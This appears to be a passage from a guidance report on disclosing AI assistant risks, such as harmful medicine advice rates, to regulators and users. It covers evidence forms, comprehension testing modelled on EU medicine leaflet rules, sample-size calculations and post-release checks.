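| **Certainty of evidence** | High that the rate is above 5 in 10,000. Low that it is below 20 in 10,000. |
| **Main reasons** | Our detector flagged 240 of 200,000 randomly chosen conversations, one per user. Three pharmacists read all 240, and a majority confirmed 180. The pharmacists also read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found one missed case. Most of the width of the range comes from our uncertainty about missed cases. |
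| **Dissent** | One pharmacist would exclude 40 of the 180 cases because the user had already arranged to see a doctor. That would lower the estimate to about 10 in 10,000. Our outside auditor thinks we should have included voice conversations. |
| **What would change the conclusion** | We are reading 12,000 more unflagged conversations. If we find nine or more missed cases in the full 15,000, the top of the range will stay above 20 in 10,000. We will repeat the test for any new version. |
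| **Action threshold** | The regulator requires us to switch off advice about medicines if the rate is above 20 in 10,000. Our estimate is below that, but the range is not. We must finish the extra reading by 31 January 2027. If the range still includes 20, the regulator will treat the rate as too high. |
| **Evidence and contact** | File 114 contains the sampling method, detector version and pharmacists' decisions. Contact the head of safety testing. |

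The estimate adds the confirmed cases, 9 in 10,000, to the missed ones, about 3 in 10,000. If the company had not looked for missed cases, it could have reported a rate of 9 in 10,000 with a range of 8 to 10, well below the threshold. A regulator who rewards narrow ranges would therefore encourage companies to check less. The form should require companies to search for missed cases and to state how many conversations reviewers read.

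Without a deadline, a company could avoid action for as long as its range included the threshold, so it would gain by leaving the range wide. The deadline makes it either pay for the extra reading or accept the restriction. Reading 12,000 conversations at two minutes each would take about 400 hours, which a large developer can afford. A regulator might give a small company more time or help with the cost.

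The two certainty ratings support different decisions. The company is sure enough that the rate exceeds 5 in 10,000 to justify warning users, and the dissenting pharmacist's count would not change that. But the company can't yet promise that the rate is below 20 in 10,000.

The entry on dissent should give the reason for the disagreement and, where possible, its effect on the estimate. From "some reviewers disagreed" alone, an official can't tell whether the dispute matters. In this case, the 40 disputed conversations raise a question about the definition, which the regulator may want to settle for every company at once.

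For a catastrophic risk, there may be no cases to count. The company can still use the form, but it should state in the likelihood entry that the range is a judgement and who made it. The entry could read, "Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the next year, in the judgement of six staff and two outside experts, who gave their estimates separately." If one of the experts thought the chance was 1 in 50, the company should record that estimate and the reasons for it under dissent.

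## Testing a notice before it is sent

A writer can follow all the evidence on numbers, words and tiers and still produce a notice that people misread. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* (Coyle and Gillies, 2020) compared seven studies on describing risks to people who are deciding whether to join a medical trial. The results conflicted, and no format was clearly best. A team therefore has to test each notice on people like its intended readers. The testing methods come mainly from medicine, and the sources cited here include no comprehension test that an AI developer, evaluator or regulator ran on its own reports.

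### Writing the questions

Before testing anything, the team should write down what a reader ought to conclude. For the sample flag notice about blood pressure tablets, that might be:

> The assistant may have given me bad advice about my tablets. Flags like this are right about 8 times in 10, but nobody has read my conversation. I should keep taking the tablets. If I have stopped, I should contact a pharmacist or doctor today.

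If the team can't agree on this paragraph, the notice isn't ready to test. The next job is to turn each part of it into a question. The table does this for the flag notice and for the following rate notice:

> In one week of December 2025, an AI detector rated about 8 in every 10,000 Claude.ai conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. We have not measured how often the detector is wrong about severe cases. We suggest checking important answers with a source outside the chat before you act on them.

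| What it tests | Flag notice | Rate notice |
|---|---|---|
| The figure | "If 100 people got this message, for about how many did the assistant really make a mistake?" (About 80) | "Out of 10,000 chats, how many got the worst rating?" (About 8) |
| Its meaning | "What may have gone wrong in your chat?" (The assistant may have said a supplement could replace the tablets) | "What do we know about what those users went on to believe?" (Nothing) |
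| The certainty | "Who or what has looked at your chat so far?" (Two automated checks, no person) | "How far would you rely on this number, and why?" (Not very far, because nobody has measured the detector's mistakes) |
| The next step | "You are still taking your tablets. What will you do with tonight's, and why?" (Take them as usual) | "The assistant says your landlord is breaking the law. What do you do before you confront him?" (Check with another source) |

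In the presentation *User test*, Sherwood, an assessor at the Swedish medicines regulator, advises against yes-or-no questions and questions whose answer is "talk to your doctor". People can guess those answers without reading the text, which is why the flag notice question is about tonight's tablets. Sherwood also recommends wording questions differently from the text, so that nobody can answer just by spotting a matching phrase.

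The test questions need a trial run too. Van Strien-Knippenberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2024), in *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, tried their questions on 67 women. They kept only questions that at most 90% of the women with low health literacy got right, because a question that nearly everyone can answer won't show which version is better. A test of a safety notice should still include an easy question if misunderstanding that point could hurt someone.

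Participants should resemble the people who will receive the notice. For the flag notice, that means chatbot users who take regular medicine, not the developer's staff. An alert for clinicians needs testing on ward staff, and a form for regulators needs testing on officials. For *Development and evaluation of user-tested Thai patient information leaflets*, researchers recruited only people with no more than secondary education. They reasonably assumed that a leaflet these people could use would suit most others. But they also required participants to explain a short article first, which excluded the weakest readers.

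### What wrong answers reveal

In an interview, the tester can ask what led someone to a wrong answer. The answers below are invented, though some are based on mistakes people made in earlier experiments.

| Wrong answer | Likely fault in the wording | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Eight in 10,000 people now believe something false." | "Potential" is easy to miss | Add "We do not know whether these users came to believe anything false" |
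| "80% of what the assistant told me was wrong." | A bare percentage | "Of 200 flagged conversations, 160 had a real problem" |
| "Someone at the company has read my chat." | "We reviewed your conversation" | "Two automated checks flagged your conversation. Nobody has read it" |
| "I should stop the tablets until I hear more." | The warning comes before the instruction | Begin with "Keep taking your tablets" |
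| "I'd ask the assistant if it was right." | The notice names nobody else to ask | Name a pharmacist or doctor |
| "It's so rare that I needn't check anything." | An average over all conversations | Add the rate for personal conversations |

If one reader in ten gives an odd answer, that person may not have been paying attention, but if three give the same odd answer, the wording is usually the cause. The team should rewrite any wording that leads even one person to stop taking a medicine.

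Sometimes a notice needs only a small change, such as a reworded heading. In *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet make it fit-for-purpose?*, Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2011) tested the information sheet for a leukaemia trial. People had trouble finding what would happen to their data under the heading "Will my taking part in this trial be kept confidential?", so the researchers changed it to "What will happen to information about me collected during the trial?"

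### How companies test medicine leaflets in the European Union

Since 2005, EU law has required companies to consult patients about the leaflet for a new medicine. The law doesn't specify a method. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one, called user testing, which most companies use.

An interviewer first tries the questions on three to six people. Ten others then read the leaflet and answer 12 to 15 questions in no more than 45 minutes. For each question, they must find the information, explain it in their own words and say what they would do. The company revises the leaflet and tests it on new people until a group of ten does well, then tests the same version on ten more.

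Passing requires 90% of participants to find each piece of information and 90% of those to understand it. That is 81% of all participants, which the guideline treats as 16 out of 20. Each question must meet this threshold separately.

Small rounds of testing usually find common faults. If a sentence misleads 20% of readers, there is an 89% chance that it will mislead at least one person in a group of ten. If it misleads 5%, the chance falls to 40%.

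A test with 20 readers gives only a rough estimate of how many people understand a notice. If 16 of the 20 answer a question correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all readers who would do so runs from about 58% to 92%. With a pass mark of 16, a question that only 65% of all readers could answer would still have about a 12% chance of passing.

Even when most people answer each question about a leaflet correctly, many can still get at least one wrong. In the leukaemia study, the final version reached the pass mark on 20 of 21 questions, but only 10 of the 20 participants got all 21 right. For an AI notice, the team should therefore also count how many people answer every safety question correctly.

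The best evidence for user testing comes from the second stage of that study, in which Knapp and colleagues randomly gave people the original sheet or the revised one. They interviewed 116 people. Among those with the revised sheet, 66% found and understood all 21 points, compared with 15% of those with the original. Seven people dropped out, all from the group with the original. If all seven had found and understood every point, that group's result would still have been only 24%.

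The improvement may be smaller for an AI notice, because the revision mainly helped people find information. On average, people failed to find 1.9 points in the original sheet and 0.4 in the revised one, but they understood nearly everything they found in either. The original sheet was ten pages long, while a notice may have ten sentences and need little searching. The result probably applies better to a long risk report. Two of the researchers had ties to companies that write, test or design such documents, and the team had written the revised sheet itself.

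Evidence about the EU requirement as a whole is weaker. *Study on the Package Leaflets and the Summaries of Product Characteristics* (Van Dijk, Patrício Monteiro and colleagues, 2014) found that leaflets written since testing became compulsory have a reputation for being clearer, but the language is still often too complex. Companies need to test only one language version, and translators sometimes turn plain words back into formal ones. Regulators may also ask for last-minute changes that nobody tests. An AI developer could easily make the same mistakes by translating a notice into 40 languages, or letting its lawyers edit the final version, without testing the result.

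Pelizzari (2024), in *The Challenges for EU User Testing Policies for Patient Information Leaflets*, notes that companies may test their own leaflets and choose the participants, and argues for independent testing. The evidence of bias comes mostly from company-funded research on medicines, not from leaflet tests, but companies that test their own leaflets still have a conflict of interest, as do AI companies that test their own notices.

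*EU Pharma Package* says a new EU directive repeals the one behind this requirement, and RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) says it enters into force on 23 December 2026. Companies will have to check what the new law requires of leaflet tests.

### When to run a randomised comparison

Interviews are a poor way to choose between two decent versions. If 12 out of 20 people understand one version and 14 out of 20 understand the other, chance could easily explain the difference. The second group may also have been better readers. Randomly assigning people to versions deals with that problem, as long as each person sees only one, because someone who has just read one version will find the other easier.

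This kind of comparison is worth the effort when millions of people will receive the notice, or when a developer wants to claim that new wording works better. If three people in ten have misread an instruction, the developer can fix it without running a comparison.

The number of people needed for each version is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers expected with each version, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means a real difference of this size would produce a significant result in 80 out of 100 such experiments.

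| Correct with the old version | Correct with the new version | People per version |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | about 80 |
| 60% | 70% | about 355 |
| 60% | 65% | about 1,470 |

Halving the difference a test needs to detect roughly quadruples the number of people required. This calculation is easy to get wrong. Knapp and colleagues expected an improvement from 25% to 50%, and said that 116 people in total would give 90% power at the 1% level. By the formula, that requires about 218 people, and 116 is enough for 80% power at the 5% level. The error did no harm because the improvement was twice as large as they expected.

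With 700 participants, the test will have to run online, probably with multiple-choice questions. Wrong answers people gave in the interviews make good options for these questions. It also helps to include a group that answers without seeing the notice, since some people will choose the right answer without it, as the trials about glasses and COVID-19 showed.

### Low numeracy, false alarm and false reassurance

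A new version of a notice can raise average understanding while helping only readers who are already good with numbers. Suppose a third of readers have low numeracy, and 40% of them understand the notice whether they see the old version or the new one. Among the other readers, understanding rises from 70% to 85%. Overall understanding then rises from 60% to 70%, and the team may miss that the new version didn't help the readers who most needed it.

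Small tests rarely include enough readers with limited health literacy. *The development and testing of a brief (‘gist-based’) supplementary colorectal cancer screening information leaflet* describes three rounds of testing with 28 people, only four of whom had limited health literacy. Van Strien-Knippenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring health literacy before their two experiments and setting quotas, so that more than 40% of each sample had low health literacy. In the first experiment, women with low health literacy were less likely to understand the gist of survival rates, and neither bar graphs nor icon arrays removed this difference.

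For an AI notice, the team could set quotas for numeracy in the same way. To detect a rise from 60% to 70% among people with low numeracy alone, it would need to test each version on about 355 of them.

The same experiments show that asking people how they feel about a notice isn't enough. With one display of side effects, women with low health literacy felt better informed than women with high health literacy, but the researchers found no matching difference in comprehension. Preference can match understanding, as in the leukaemia study, where 87% preferred the revised sheet. But in West and Brase's prenatal screening study, people's ratings of usefulness did not match their understanding. A team can ask which version people prefer, but only after measuring what they understood.

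People who misunderstand a notice can be too worried or not worried enough, and the two mistakes may cancel out in an average. If 80 in 100 flags are right, but half of the participants think 60 are and the other half think all 100 are, the average answer is correct even though every participant is wrong. The team should therefore count false alarm and false reassurance separately, as the invented results below illustrate.

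| Reader's conclusion | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 72% |
| False alarm: "The assistant has definitely harmed me" | 24% | 6% |
| False reassurance: "I can ignore this" | 6% | 22% |

Version B has the higher score, but it leaves almost four times as many people ready to ignore a warning. For a notice about blood pressure tablets, version A is safer, though the team should still try to make it less frightening. For a notice about an assistant that overpraises poems, version B is probably better. The team should decide which mistake matters more before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick whichever measure supports the version it already prefers.

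Serious mistakes are often uncommon, so testing for them takes more participants. Showing that a new version cuts false reassurance from 10% to 5% would take about 435 participants per version.

### After release

Volunteers who imagine receiving a notice may not behave like a worried user who gets a real one. The developer should send two or three of the test questions to a random sample of recipients a few days after they get the notice. It can also count how many people ask for a human review, contact support or turn the notices off, though Sherwood warns that a lack of complaints doesn't mean people are satisfied. People who ignored the notice will probably ignore the survey too, so the replies are likely to overstate how well recipients understood the notice.

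The developer should decide in advance what result would make it change the wording. For example, it might rewrite the flag notice if fewer than 90% of respondents know to keep taking their tablets, or if anyone reports stopping them because of the notice.

EU medicines law offers a model for making the change. Under a text of the new directive published by the Council of the EU, a safety committee normally has 60 days to make a recommendation about an urgent concern. If it wants a leaflet changed, it must suggest the new wording and where it should go. Once the member states agree, the company must submit an updated leaflet by a set deadline. An AI developer could likewise record the fault, the replacement sentence, its place in the notice and the date by which every language version will include it.

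Ten interviews are usually enough to check that a new sentence hasn't created a new problem. If the old wording might lead someone to stop a medicine, the developer should replace it at once and do the interviews afterwards. It should also send a correction to everyone who received the old version, so it needs to keep a record of which wording each user saw.

The developer has to review a new sample of flagged conversations whenever it updates the detector or the assistant, because an update can make the notice wrong. For example, a finding of "a real problem in 160" of 200 flagged conversations describes only one version of the detector.
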